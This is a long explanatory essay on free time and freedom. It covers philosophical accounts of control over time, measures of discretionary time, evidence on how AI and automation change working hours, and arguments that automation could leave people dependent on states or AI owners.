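Rose thinks political philosophers overlooked time partly because they thought of it as leisure, such as sport or going to the theatre. Liberals generally believe governments should not favour one idea of a good life over another, so they are wary of policies that promote leisure. But free time, like money, is useful whatever a person wants to do. A government can protect it without favouring prayer over surfing or working on a novel.

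Philosophers also assumed that a fair distribution of money would produce a fair distribution of time, because people with enough money can work less or pay others to do their chores. Rose calls this the *time-money substitutability claim* and argues that it fails for two reasons.

First, workers can't trade pay for free time in whatever amount they like. Suppose the clerk would happily work three days a week for 60 per cent of her pay, but the firm will only employ a full-time clerk. A grant of £5,000 a year would make her richer but give her no more free time unless she quit. Tom Parr, who introduces the same set of papers on Rose's book, reports that more than 30 per cent of people in paid work in the UK would like to work fewer hours, and that some of them would accept less pay to do so.

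The second reason is that money can't meet every basic need. Bamford explains in a review of Rose's book that nobody can pay someone else to sleep or wash for them. Some disabled people also need longer than others to look after themselves, so two people with equal incomes can have unequal amounts of free time.

The first reason weakens as the sum of money grows. Someone with enough to live on can leave a job that demands too many hours, and this may persuade the employer to require fewer. Money can give people time only by making it possible to leave. The second reason holds at any level of income.

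Rose (2017) also argues, in *Justice and the Resource of Time*, that people need either control over when their free time comes or predictable periods of it long enough to use, and that some of it must overlap with other people's free time. Rose describes four workers who may have enough free hours in total but can't use them well. A shop worker has to work evenings and weekends and is free only when her friends are at work. A live-in nanny has free time only in short gaps between duties. A warehouse worker has to do overtime without notice, and a waiter is on call.

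The argument leaves open how much free time is fair. According to von Platz (2017), in *Free Time, Freedom, and Fairness*, it establishes a claim to a fair share at most in the sense that people should get what they are due. Rose accepts that theories of justice will interpret the principle differently. Some would guarantee everybody enough time to use their basic rights, and others would aim for something closer to equal shares.

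Another critic, Lucas Stanczyk, asked whether the argument would protect the wrong people. Well-paid professionals complain loudly about their hours, but many could afford to work less. Rose replies that if protecting their time took resources away from people with worse options, their long hours should count as a choice. She doubts that this conflict always arises, since long hours at the top may create a culture in which nobody feels able to go home.

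### Measuring control over time

To tell whether someone works long hours by choice, we need to know how many hours they have to work. *Discretionary Time* (Goodin, Rice and colleagues, 2008) develops a measure for this purpose. *Spare time* is what remains of the week after the paid work, household work and personal care a person actually does. *Discretionary time* is what would remain if the person did only as much of each as they need to reach a basic standard of living.

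The measure works like a poverty line. Necessary paid work is the time a person would need to earn a poverty-level income at their own wage. Necessary household work is half the median for people in similar households, and necessary personal care is 80 per cent of the median. If the median person spends 30 hours a week on housework and 87.5 on sleeping, eating and washing, the necessary amounts are 15 and 70 hours.

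Suppose the clerk's manager works 55 hours a week at £30 an hour, and the clerk works 40 hours at about £14.40. The poverty line is £300 a week, and neither of them does more housework or personal care than necessary.

| Hours per week | Manager | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care | 70 | 70 |
| Housework | 15 | 15 |
| Paid work they do | 55 | 40 |
| Paid work they would need to do | 10 | 21 |
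| Spare time | 28 | 43 |
| Discretionary time | 73 | 62 |

The manager has 15 fewer hours of spare time than the clerk but 11 more hours of discretionary time, because she could live at the basic standard on 10 hours' pay. She is busier but, by this measure, has more control over her time. In *The time-pressure illusion*, Goodin, Rice and colleagues argue that much of the time pressure people feel comes from doing more than they strictly need to.

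Goodin (2017), in *Freeing Up Time*, reports that people of prime working age in the countries studied did about 38 hours of paid work a week, roughly half of it by choice. In the United States, members of childless two-earner couples had about 94 hours of discretionary time a week, and single parents had 51. In Sweden the figures were 95 and 70. Public policy probably explains some of the gap between American and Swedish single parents, though even with Swedish support, single parents had 25 fewer hours than members of childless two-earner couples.

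The manager's 73 hours depend on the assumption that she could find a job for 10 hours a week at the same hourly wage. Few firms want a finance manager for 10 hours, so she may have to choose between working 55 hours and not working. This is Rose's point about employers and indivisible jobs, and it means that discretionary time can overstate the control people have. Discretionary time can also rise without anyone's life improving. If everyone starts rushing their meals and the median time spent on food drops from 10 hours a week to 5, necessary time drops from 5 hours to 2.5, and everybody appears to gain 2.5 hours.

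Rose would instead estimate how much time people in given circumstances objectively need. If rich workers commute for an hour because they like living in the suburbs, and poor workers do so because they can't afford to live closer, Rose would count only the poor workers' journeys as necessary. Goodin objects that nobody could collect such information for each individual, and that governments need general rules. Rose accepts a compromise in which officials make estimates for groups of people in similar circumstances. They still disagree about whether what other people do should determine how much time is necessary.

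### An employer's power over hours

None of these measures records who could take a person's time away. Republican political philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) define freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with you, even if they never use it. *Domination and the (Instrumental) Case for Free Time* (Lim, 2017) explains the idea using the work of Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people under it. Even a dictator who cares about her subjects dominates them, because they depend on her goodwill.

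Suppose the clerk's contract requires 40 hours a week and any overtime that the business needs. Her manager is considerate and has never asked her to stay late. A time diary would show that her evenings are her own, but republicans would say they aren't, because she can't promise to collect her son at five every day without relying on the manager's kindness. She may also avoid complaining about other things to keep that kindness.

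Lim draws on the political theorist Alex Gourevitch to distinguish two forms of domination at work. *Personal domination* is a boss's power to give orders that the contract doesn't specify. This power can extend beyond working hours, since only about half of American workers have even partial legal protection against dismissal for what they say off duty. *Structural domination* arises because people who own no productive property must work for some employer. They may accept longer hours and lower pay than they would if they had another way to support themselves.

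Domination is worse when it is harder to leave a job. A professor with several job offers has much less to fear from a bad boss than a worker whom no one else would hire. Employers therefore gain power over their staff's hours when other jobs become scarce. If AI reduces hiring for office work, a clerk could lose some control over her evenings while keeping her job, her pay and her 40-hour week.

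Competition between employers is one protection for workers. Lim concentrates on others, such as unions that can challenge decisions and company boards that include workers. These take time to set up and run, because workers have to recruit members, learn their rights, attend meetings and often fight the employer for years. This makes it hard for people with no free time to win more of it.

Lim admits that this argument directly supports only time for political activity. The state could set aside, say, five hours a week for it, but would have to spy on people to check that they used the time for politics, which would be a new form of domination. Lim concludes that the state should give people free time and let them choose how to use it. Lim also accepts that most people may never use it for politics. If they don't, the time does little to protect them from domination, and the case for giving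 it to them depends on the alternatives being worse.

Rose suggests a more direct argument, using Pettit's idea that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Someone who is always on call may have to flatter a supervisor to get a Saturday off for a funeral. On this argument, the loss of standing matters in itself, whatever the worker would have done with the day off.

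A person can have a lot of free time without being free from domination, and vice versa. A self-employed translator who works 70 hours a week to pay the rent has no boss but very little free time. A man who lives on a rich brother's allowance has all day to himself, but the brother could stop paying tomorrow. Secure control over one's time requires both enough free hours and protection from anyone who could take them away.

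### Is freedom an inner state?

One objection is that real freedom doesn't depend on control over one's time. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that most of the world is outside our control and that we can be free by governing our own minds. Hunter uses this in *About Free Time* to question whether choosing how to spend our hours makes us free. He draws an analogy with chess, where a brilliant player who can predict her opponent has only one sensible move, while a beginner sees many. If understanding more leaves us with fewer options, freedom may not consist of having options. Hunter adds that most lottery winners keep working.

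Both examples are compatible with caring about control. The brilliant player has one sensible move, but she finds it by her own judgement, and her situation would be different if someone else were moving her pieces. The lottery winner who keeps her job may work the same hours as before, but she knows she could stop, and her employer has lost most of its power over those hours.

Inner freedom and control over one's time seem to be different goods. Epictetus is right that people can keep some independence of mind in terrible conditions, but if freedom were only that, a slave could be as free as anyone else, and we could not say that slavery takes away his freedom. Hunter himself recommends studying the liberal arts as a path to freedom for people with little free time, but study also takes some time.

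The objection does show that time alone is not enough. Rosa Terlazzo, another of Rose's critics, imagines Irma, a housewife with plenty of money and free time who believes that a woman must devote herself entirely to her home. Irma takes no part in politics or community life because she doesn't feel entitled to. Rose agrees that people like Irma lack something they need, and that schools should help people see that their time is theirs to use. Goodin separately argues that control over time doesn't guarantee a good life, just as a miser can be rich and live badly.

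### Freedom inside work

Other critics say that advocates of free time look for freedom in the wrong place, because people can be free while they work. In *Arendt's Anti-Humanism of Labour*, Smith describes how the French sociologist Georges Friedmann made this argument in the mid-twentieth century. Factories had broken work into small repetitive tasks, and engineers treated workers as parts of a machine. Friedmann replied that even the simplest task involves the whole person and affects the worker's mind and character as well as the body.

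Friedmann thought work could be reformed without giving up modern industry. Workers could rotate between tasks and receive more training, so that they used more of their abilities and understood the whole process. They could have a say in planning the work, which he considered more ambitious because it would reduce the divide between managers and staff. They could also take pride in their work and have others recognise it, though he accepted that an assembly worker would never have a craftsman's satisfaction. He also noticed that people differ in how much repetition bores them, so no single reform would suit everyone.

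The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who also worried about what would happen to a labouring society without labour, called this "humanism of labour" a contradiction in terms. In her view, labour serves survival and can't provide the personal fulfilment Friedmann hoped for. Her objection has the same problem Neuhouser found in Marx, since an activity can keep people alive and still mean something to them.

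If Friedmann is right, software can make a job more or less free without changing its hours. When software takes over a clerk's invoice typing, she may start settling disputes and helping redesign the accounts system, which uses more of her abilities and gives her more say. If she instead spends the day approving whatever the software puts on her screen, she uses less of her abilities and has less say.

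Catholic teaching also treats work as part of a good human life. Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter *Rerum Novarum* called for limits on working hours and a living wage. It held that a worker who accepts harsh terms out of necessity or fear suffers an injustice, which is close to what republicans now call structural domination. John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens* (1981) added that the value of work comes primarily from the person who does it, not from the product. Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

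The view that people can be free at work counts against Marx's claim that true freedom lies only beyond necessary work, but much less against the arguments of Hägglund, Goodin and Rose. Hägglund already includes meaningful work in free time, and Goodin argues that people should have choices inside their jobs as well as over how long they work. Rose's argument still holds because a person who works 80 hours a week in an absorbing job has little time to vote, worship or see friends.

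If a job only provides income and takes up time, a clerk who loses it and receives the same income for life gains 40 hours a week. But if she also used her abilities there, had a say and earned other people's respect, the payment replaces only part of what she lost. How large that part is depends on the job and on whether she can find the same things elsewhere.

### Commitments that people choose

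Most people fill their time with obligations. Parents, carers and members of a choir all have to be in certain places at certain times, and few would say they gave up their freedom by taking on these roles. In their book, Goodin and colleagues joke that people who want the most control over their time should marry, never have children, never divorce if they do have children, and perhaps move to Sweden. But a measure that makes childless people look freest may be based on a misunderstanding of what freedom is for.

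An interviewer for the Carnegie Council's *PER Episode 6 Transcript* asked whether choosing to raise a child is like choosing to rent an expensive flat. The measure of discretionary time treats them differently. Extra hours worked to pay a high rent count as a choice, because the person could live somewhere cheaper. Hours of housework and childcare count partly as necessary, because the measure compares parents with other parents. Rose likewise counts basic care for children as necessary, up to a point. This care is necessary even if the parent chose to have the child, because a parent can't simply stop feeding a child once it exists.

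Hägglund argues that commitments of this kind don't reduce freedom. When we love someone, acting for their sake expresses who we are, and even exhausting demands can be ones we make on ourselves. This seems right about many parents, but the lost hours still matter. A single mother with 51 discretionary hours may endorse every minute she spends with her daughter and still have no evening free for a union meeting. She is acting freely, but she has less time to use her other freedoms.

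People also need control over their time to make commitments. The clerk can promise to coach a football team on Thursdays only if she knows nobody else can claim her Thursdays. If her employer can call her in at a day's notice, she has to make the promise conditionally or not at all.

The clerk also chose her job and signed the contract, but agreeing to work doesn't justify every power that her employer then has over her hours. Lim gives the example of a woman who chooses to marry Adam and not Ben, knowing that Adam is more controlling. Her free choice doesn't make it acceptable for Adam to control her. Whether the employer's power over the clerk's hours is justified depends on whether she can challenge the employer's decisions and how much she would lose by leaving.

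## Does automation give people more time of their own?

Workers in rich countries put in about half as many hours a year as they did in the late nineteenth century, but the American working week has hardly changed since 1970. AI has so far saved American workers about 2 per cent of their hours, and there is little sign that they finish work earlier as a result. People who lose their jobs gain far more free time than that, but tend to be less satisfied with their lives.

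### What Keynes predicted

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought that relative needs might have no limit, but that people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn their energy to other things.

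Keynes proposed the 15-hour week as a way to share out whatever work was left, in three-hour shifts, because he thought the habit of working was so deep that people would still want a little to do. He was not estimating how much work society would need. He expected machines to put people out of work along the way, a problem he called "technological unemployment" and considered temporary.

Output has grown about as fast as Keynes hoped, but working hours have fallen less than he expected. The Harvard economist Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, calculated that US output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. Full-time workers in America worked 69 hours a week in 1830 and 47 in 1930. The average fell to just under 39 by 1970 and was still 38.5 in 2012. Keynes's forecast went beyond the trend even in 1930,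 because a repeat of the previous century's fall of 22 hours would have given a 25-hour week.

Technical progress was also much too slow for both halves of the forecast to come true. If Americans produce eight times as much per person on 38.5 hours a week, they would produce only about three times as much on 15 hours, assuming the same share of people worked and output per hour stayed the same. That is below the bottom of Keynes's range.

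### How far hours have fallen

In the late nineteenth century the average worker in today's rich countries worked between 2,700 and 3,500 hours a year, according to Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half*. The figure is now between 1,300 and 1,800. The comparison may exaggerate the fall, because the figures up to 1938 cover full-time production workers and the later ones cover all workers, including part-timers. Our World in Data still considers the early figures a good approximation.

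*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates working hours worldwide since 1800. Output per hour rose 24-fold, and yearly hours per worker fell from about 3,200 to 2,100. People took roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the gain as shorter hours and the rest as more goods and services. On average, hours fell by about 0.15 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in output per hour. At that rate, an eightfold rise would cut a 47-hour week to about 34 hours, and a 15-hour week would require a rise of about 2,000-fold. Andreescu and colleagues warn against assuming that this ratio will hold automatically, because they think hours fall only when people organise to shorten them.

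In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) used household surveys from 160 countries to measure hours per adult instead of per worker. They found that people in their teens and over 60 work less as countries get richer, and that schooling and pensions explain this better than income does. But Americans aged 20 to 59, including those with no job, averaged about 30 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and average about 30 today. Men's hours fell and women's rose by the same amount. For example, a couple who now work 35 and 25 paid hours a week average 30 each, the same as a couple in 1900 in which the man worked 60 and the woman worked none.

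These figures leave out cooking, cleaning and childcare, so they can't show whether the modern couple has more time to themselves. Washing machines may have given the wife more free time than any change in paid work did. Andreescu and colleagues point out that no survey measured time use rigorously before the 1960s. In the surveys that exist, women work longer than men in total, in rich and poor countries alike.

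### Why hours stopped falling

Friedman blames inequality. The median American family's income grew by 2.8 per cent a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then until 2012. The average hourly wage of workers below supervisor level was $21.23 in 1973 and $20.13 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. If a clerk's hourly pay hasn't risen for 40 years, she can't work a shorter week without earning less.

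The main strength of this explanation is that it fits the timing. Friedman considers whether people now work longer because offices are more pleasant than farms, or because they make their friends at work. Both may be true, but Americans were moving from farms to offices long before the 1970s, and their working hours kept falling as they moved.

Slow pay growth doesn't explain the gap between the United States and Europe, where the average worker works about 1,600 hours a year. Andreescu and colleagues emphasise workers' bargaining power. Most of the world's reduction in hours came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were growing, and it was largest in Europe, where they were strongest. Gethin and Saez reach a similar view from recent data. People in high-tax countries such as France work less, but the link with tax disappears after allowing for regulation of working time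 and the share of people with formal contracts. Neither result proves that unions or laws caused the fall in hours, since rich countries with strong unions differ from others in many ways. But both fit Marx's observation that higher productivity makes a shorter working day possible but doesn't by itself shorten it.

Keynes's own theory suggests that relative needs keep people working. If people want a bigger house because their neighbours have one, they will never feel rich enough to stop. Friedman accepts that habits and social comparison play a part. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, doubts that wants are endless by nature. In *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, he dates the race to consume to the late nineteenth century at the earliest, and cites surveys in which people in most developed countries say they would rather work less. Some might accept less pay in return. People who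 say this may not act on it, but as Rose argued, many can't because their employers offer only full-time jobs.

High earners' long hours are harder to explain, because their incomes did rise. Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano found that the share of American men regularly working more than 48 hours a week grew most among the highly educated and highly paid, mainly during the 1980s. Most were salaried, so the extra hours brought no overtime pay, though they may have led to promotion. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that, over the same decades, the least educated adults gained the most leisure, probably in part because some couldn't find work.

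### What workers do with the time AI saves

The best data on AI and working time in the United States come from the survey that Meng and Chen used to judge the null results on employment. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run it online every quarter with a representative sample of adults aged 18 to 64. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed people who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent. These hours estimates are rough. Using the November 2024 survey, the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* could only put the share between 1.3 and 5.4 per cent.

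FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) shows the time saved by AI rising from 1.4 per cent of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. To measure this, the researchers ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, with answers ranging from under one hour to over four, and count non-users as saving nothing. Averaged over all workers, 2.2 per cent of a 40-hour week is about 53 minutes. Only about two in five workers use AI in a given week, so those who do save a little over two hours each on average.

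The survey question measures how much longer the same work would have taken, but not what workers did with the time they saved. A clerk who finishes her reminders an hour early might go home, take on more accounts or drink tea at her desk, and the survey would record an hour saved in each case.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 about how AI had changed the time each task took and the amount they produced. Those who had used AI in the previous week spent 3.8 per cent less time actually working, although about half of them reported little or no saving. People who saved more time did not tend to produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Part of the saved time went into breaks and idle moments, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work. Workers who saved time were also more satisfied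 with their jobs.

All of these answers rely on people's memories and their own estimates of output. If they are accurate, Korean workers have gained some idle time but little control over it, because they remain at their desks. A clerk with a spare half-hour at three o'clock can't use it to collect her son from school, and she may lose it if her manager notices and objects. The Danish finding that chatbot users' recorded hours didn't change is consistent with this, because payroll records include idle time at work.

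### Does AI make work longer or more intense?

The only large experiment on this question found that AI shortened one kind of evening work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The researchers gave a random half access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, and tracked everyone's use of Microsoft software for six months.

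Before the experiment, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email, 2.2 of them outside normal hours. Access to Copilot cut the total by 1.3 hours and the out-of-hours part by 18 minutes. People who used it in most weeks saved 3.6 hours in total and 50 minutes out of hours. Time in meetings did not change. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle email on their own, whereas shortening a meeting needs everybody's agreement, and few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot. Most of the research team worked for Microsoft, which sells the product, but random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. The data covered only work in Microsoft's programs, so they don't show whether the total working day got shorter.

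Evidence from time diaries suggests that people in jobs more exposed to AI have less time of their own. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did the day before in 15-minute blocks. The sample has 124,385 people interviewed between 2004 and 2023, excluding the technology sector. The paper measures each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing the occupation's tasks with the text of AI patents. A job three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week than a job a quarter of the way up. After ChatGPT's launch, the more exposed workers' hours rose by a further 3.75 a week relative to the others. The lost leisure was mostly time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, not screen time.

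The 3.75 hours are hard to attribute entirely to AI. In late 2024 the average American worker used generative AI for about 4 per cent of work hours, or 1.6 hours a week, and the diaries end a year earlier. Even allowing for heavier use in exposed jobs, AI would have had to add more hours of work than most people spent using it. Offices were also still recovering from the pandemic in 2023, and people had been doing many of the exposed jobs from home.

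Working hours rose more where a few employers dominated local hiring for an occupation, which left workers with less power to refuse longer hours. After the switch to remote work in 2020, hours also rose more in jobs where AI could monitor staff. Both findings suggest that employers claimed the time saved by automation where they could.

The most detailed account of how this might happen comes from Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan at Berkeley, who followed a US technology company with 200 employees for eight months in 2025. Ye observed people at work and held more than 40 interviews. She told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that AI intensified work in three ways. People took on tasks that used to be someone else's. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening because it was so easy to start something. They also kept several tasks running at once, checking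 on AI agents while they wrote or sat in meetings.

The workers took on the extra work without being ordered to. They enjoyed the momentum at the time, but when they looked back over longer periods, they described feeling busier and less able to switch off. Ye worries that managers then come to expect the extra output as normal. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Willison (2026) recognised the pattern and called his own AI-assisted work exhausting. The study covered one technology firm with keen users, so we can't tell how common any of this is, and it had no comparison group.

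The most alarming figures come from software that monitors employees' computers, but they are poor evidence of longer days. Fortune (2026) reports that ActivTrak, which sells such software, compared the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time on email rose by 104 per cent, time on messaging by 145 per cent, and every category of work by at least 27 per cent. If the whole day had grown that much, an average of 8 hours 53 minutes would have become more than 11 hours. Yet ActivTrak also found that the average workday across all its users had shrunk to 8 hours 44 minutes. The increases probably reflect what the software counts, or people adopting AI when they were getting busier.

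Dillon's experiment and the Berkeley study may both be right. Other people decide how many emails a worker gets, so answering them faster leaves spare time. A programmer can always think of another feature to build, so the time saved fills up with more work. The accounts clerk's invoices are more like email, so whether she gains any time depends on what her employer gives her to do next.

### When paid work stops altogether

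Losing a job frees far more time than any software does. In a 1930 essay, Keynes dreaded what people would do with so much leisure, and within two years researchers were studying how people in the Austrian village of Marienthal spent their time after most families there had lost their work.

Marienthal, near Vienna, depended on a textile factory that closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied its roughly 1,500 residents in 1931 and 1932, when about three-quarters of families were living on unemployment relief. They visited homes, collected time sheets, counted library loans and timed people walking along the main street.

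The villagers did less with their free time than when they were working. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often, and many struggled to say how they had filled the hours between meals. Women who had also lost factory jobs still had homes to run, on less money, and their days kept a routine.

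Modern Americans use the time more fully, though not in ways that suggest greater freedom. Using the American Time Use Survey for 2003 to 2010, Aguiar, Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis found that about 30 per cent of the work hours lost in the Great Recession went to housework and similar tasks, and about 50 per cent to leisure, mostly sleep and television. Looking for work took between 2 and 6 per cent, which would be at most two and a half hours a week for someone who lost a 40-hour job.

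Retired people's days look much like unemployed people's. Americans over 65 watch more than four hours of television a day. But unemployment makes people much less satisfied with their lives, and retirement usually doesn't, so the number of free hours can't explain the difference.

### Income, structure and status

Lost income partly explains why unemployed people fare worse than retirees. In Marienthal, families the researchers judged "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per person and those they judged apathetic had 19, after adjusting for children's smaller needs. Aguiar and Hurst found that retired Americans spend less on food but eat about as well, because they shop and cook more carefully, while the unemployed eat somewhat worse. Retirees have usually had years to prepare for losing their wage, and a pension is more predictable than a benefit that may run out.

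Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men through the 1980s and found that losing a job reduced life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. In her later work, Jahoda named five things a job provides besides pay, which Spence's *The Future of Leisure* (2026) lists as time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and regular activity.

The evidence for status is the clearest, because one study nearly isolates its effect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data to follow people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their days and incomes changed little, but their life satisfaction rose. It did not rise among people who retired from a job. The most likely reason is that nobody expects a pensioner to work, so the people who had been unemployed could stop feeling that they had failed.

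The case for structure rests more on observation. The women of Marienthal shared their husbands' poverty but kept a routine, and they seemed to lose their sense of time much less. Yet many wanted to return to the factory, and not only for the wages, even though they had done the housework on top of their factory jobs. Housework gave them a timetable, but it didn't replace the company of other workers. Men and women in 1930s Austria differed in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much structure matters on its own.

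Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to recall the previous day and rate how they felt during each activity. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt sadder than employed people doing the same things, but their days were about as pleasant overall because they spent the working hours on activities they enjoyed more than work. This suggests that free time has some value even to people who didn't choose it.

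### Idle hours and controlled hours

Time diaries record what people did, not whether they could have done something else, so no survey directly measures how much of their free time unemployed people control. The measure of discretionary time gives an idea of the gap between the free time people have and the time they control.

The accounts clerk still needs 85 hours a week for housework and personal care, and £300 a week to reach the poverty line. Whether she is laid off or retires, her spare time rises from 43 hours a week to 83. If she retires on a pension of £300, she needs no paid work, and all 83 hours are hers. If she is laid off and receives a benefit of £100, she needs another £200, or about 14 hours' work at her old wage of £14.40 an hour. By this measure, she would have 69 discretionary hours, seven more than in her job, but she doesn't really have those hours to herself if nobody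 will hire her for the other 14.

The two quantities therefore differ most for people who have lost a wage and can't replace it, and least for those with a secure pension. For people in work, the gap is smaller but in the same direction. The Korean workers' extra breaks are free time that an employer could take back, and the Berkeley employees gave up their evenings without being asked. In Microsoft's experiment, people did regain a few minutes of the evening, from work they could reorganise without permission.

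## Could the end of paid work end freedom over time?

Several writers argue that the end of paid work could leave most people with less freedom, even if it gave them more time. Whoever supports people without wages may decide what they can do with that time. Pensioners are the best evidence that this need not happen, since they live without wages and choose how to spend their days. The danger is greater if governments and companies no longer need workers, because people would then have less power to stop them from changing the terms of that support.

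### Who makes the claim

In a 2022 essay from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned that as machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose "economic and political bargaining power" and depend more on those who control the technology. Drago and Laine go further in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect that unless societies act, AI will leave most people relying, at best, on the charity of states and companies that have no use for them.

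Those warnings are mainly about power and income. Freese (2026), in *Post-work is not post-power*, applies a similar thought to time. Freese imagines a society that shares the gains from AI and cuts the working week to 20 hours without halving incomes. Freese writes that this would make people freer, but that having time and knowing what to do with one's life are different forms of freedom.

### The dependence argument

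None of these writers sets out the whole argument about income step by step. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Control over one's time requires the means to live, as well as empty hours.
2. Most people get those means by selling their labour. Because employers need it, workers also have some power to refuse bad terms.
3. Automation could make most people's labour worth too little to live on.
4. The owners of AI or the state would then have to support them, and could set the terms.
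5. People would therefore lose control over their time, even though nobody employed them.

*The Human Utility Factor* (2026) supports the first premise. It proposes a measure of welfare that draws on economist Amartya Sen's idea of agency, the ability to pursue goals one has reason to value. By this measure, a worker who earns less than she needs to live on has no meaningful agency, however few hours she works.

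The third premise is uncertain, because wages could keep rising if investment outpaced automation.

For the accounts clerk, discretionary time, the hours left after the work she needs to do, shows what a lower wage would mean. Personal care and housework leave her 83 hours a week, and a basic standard of living costs £300. If she receives an unconditional income of G pounds a week and can earn w pounds an hour, then:

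discretionary hours = 83 − (300 − G) ÷ w

| Hourly wage | Unconditional income per week | Paid hours she needs | Discretionary hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | £0 | 10 | 73 |
| £14.40 (her present wage) | £0 | 21 | 62 |
| £5 | £0 | 60 | 23 |
| £3 | £0 | 100 | None |
| £3 | £150 | 50 | 33 |
| Any | £300 | 0 | 83 |

At £3 an hour she would need to work 100 hours but has only 83 available, so she would fall £51 short even if she worked all of them. Her discretionary time runs out at a wage of about £3.61 an hour. Above that point, a wage cut of a given size takes more of her time the lower her wage already is. A cut from £30 to £14.40 takes 11 hours, while a cut from £14.40 to £5 takes 39.

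Prices matter as much as wages. If AI made basic goods so cheap that she could live on about £62 a week, a wage of £3 an hour would leave her the 62 discretionary hours she has now. Rent and energy would have to become much cheaper too.

The last row of the table is the same whether the £300 comes to her by legal right or because an official approves it each week. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the payer will stop, the chance that the income lasts 20 years is only 36 per cent, and she can't plan around it. Even if the payments never stop, she may keep quiet when she disagrees with the payer. Republican philosophers would call this domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses Philip Pettit's term "antipower" for what she lacks, which is the ability to exert power in return over the people and institutions that govern her life.

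She would not need anyone's support if she owned enough capital. An income of £300 a week is £15,600 a year, which requires savings of £390,000 at a 4 per cent return, or £78,000 if AI raised returns to 20 per cent. The argument therefore applies to people who have neither enough savings nor a secure legal right to an income.

### Would states and companies still need people?

The fourth premise requires a reason to think that the payers would use their power badly, not just the fact that somebody else would be paying. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states treat citizens fairly well partly because they need them. Citizens supply labour, pay taxes and serve in the army, which has given governments reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what even a dictator can do.

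AI could weaken each of these ties. A government that taxed AI profits would depend less on skilled, productive citizens. Automated surveillance and weapons would make protest less effective, and would not refuse orders as soldiers can. Democracies might keep holding elections while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, apply them and explain what they mean.

Income support might make this problem worse. If people lost their wages to automation and the state replaced that income, they would lose their economic influence over the state while it gained economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy onto politics. People could still vote, but they would depend for food and rent on the government they were trying to influence.

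Drago and Laine support a similar argument with evidence from countries that depend on natural resources. A government that earns its money from oil has less reason to educate its people, since it doesn't need to tax their earnings. Political scientists call such countries *rentier states*, and they call the tendency for resource wealth to go with poverty and bad government the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

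The resource curse is real, but its effects vary widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how much each ruler feared losing power. That explanation partly supports Drago and Laine, who expect AI to make revolts easier to prevent.

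Norway avoided the resource curse through good government. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and a 4 per cent return would pay each of them about $230 a week. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is much more reassuring for people in established democracies than for people elsewhere.

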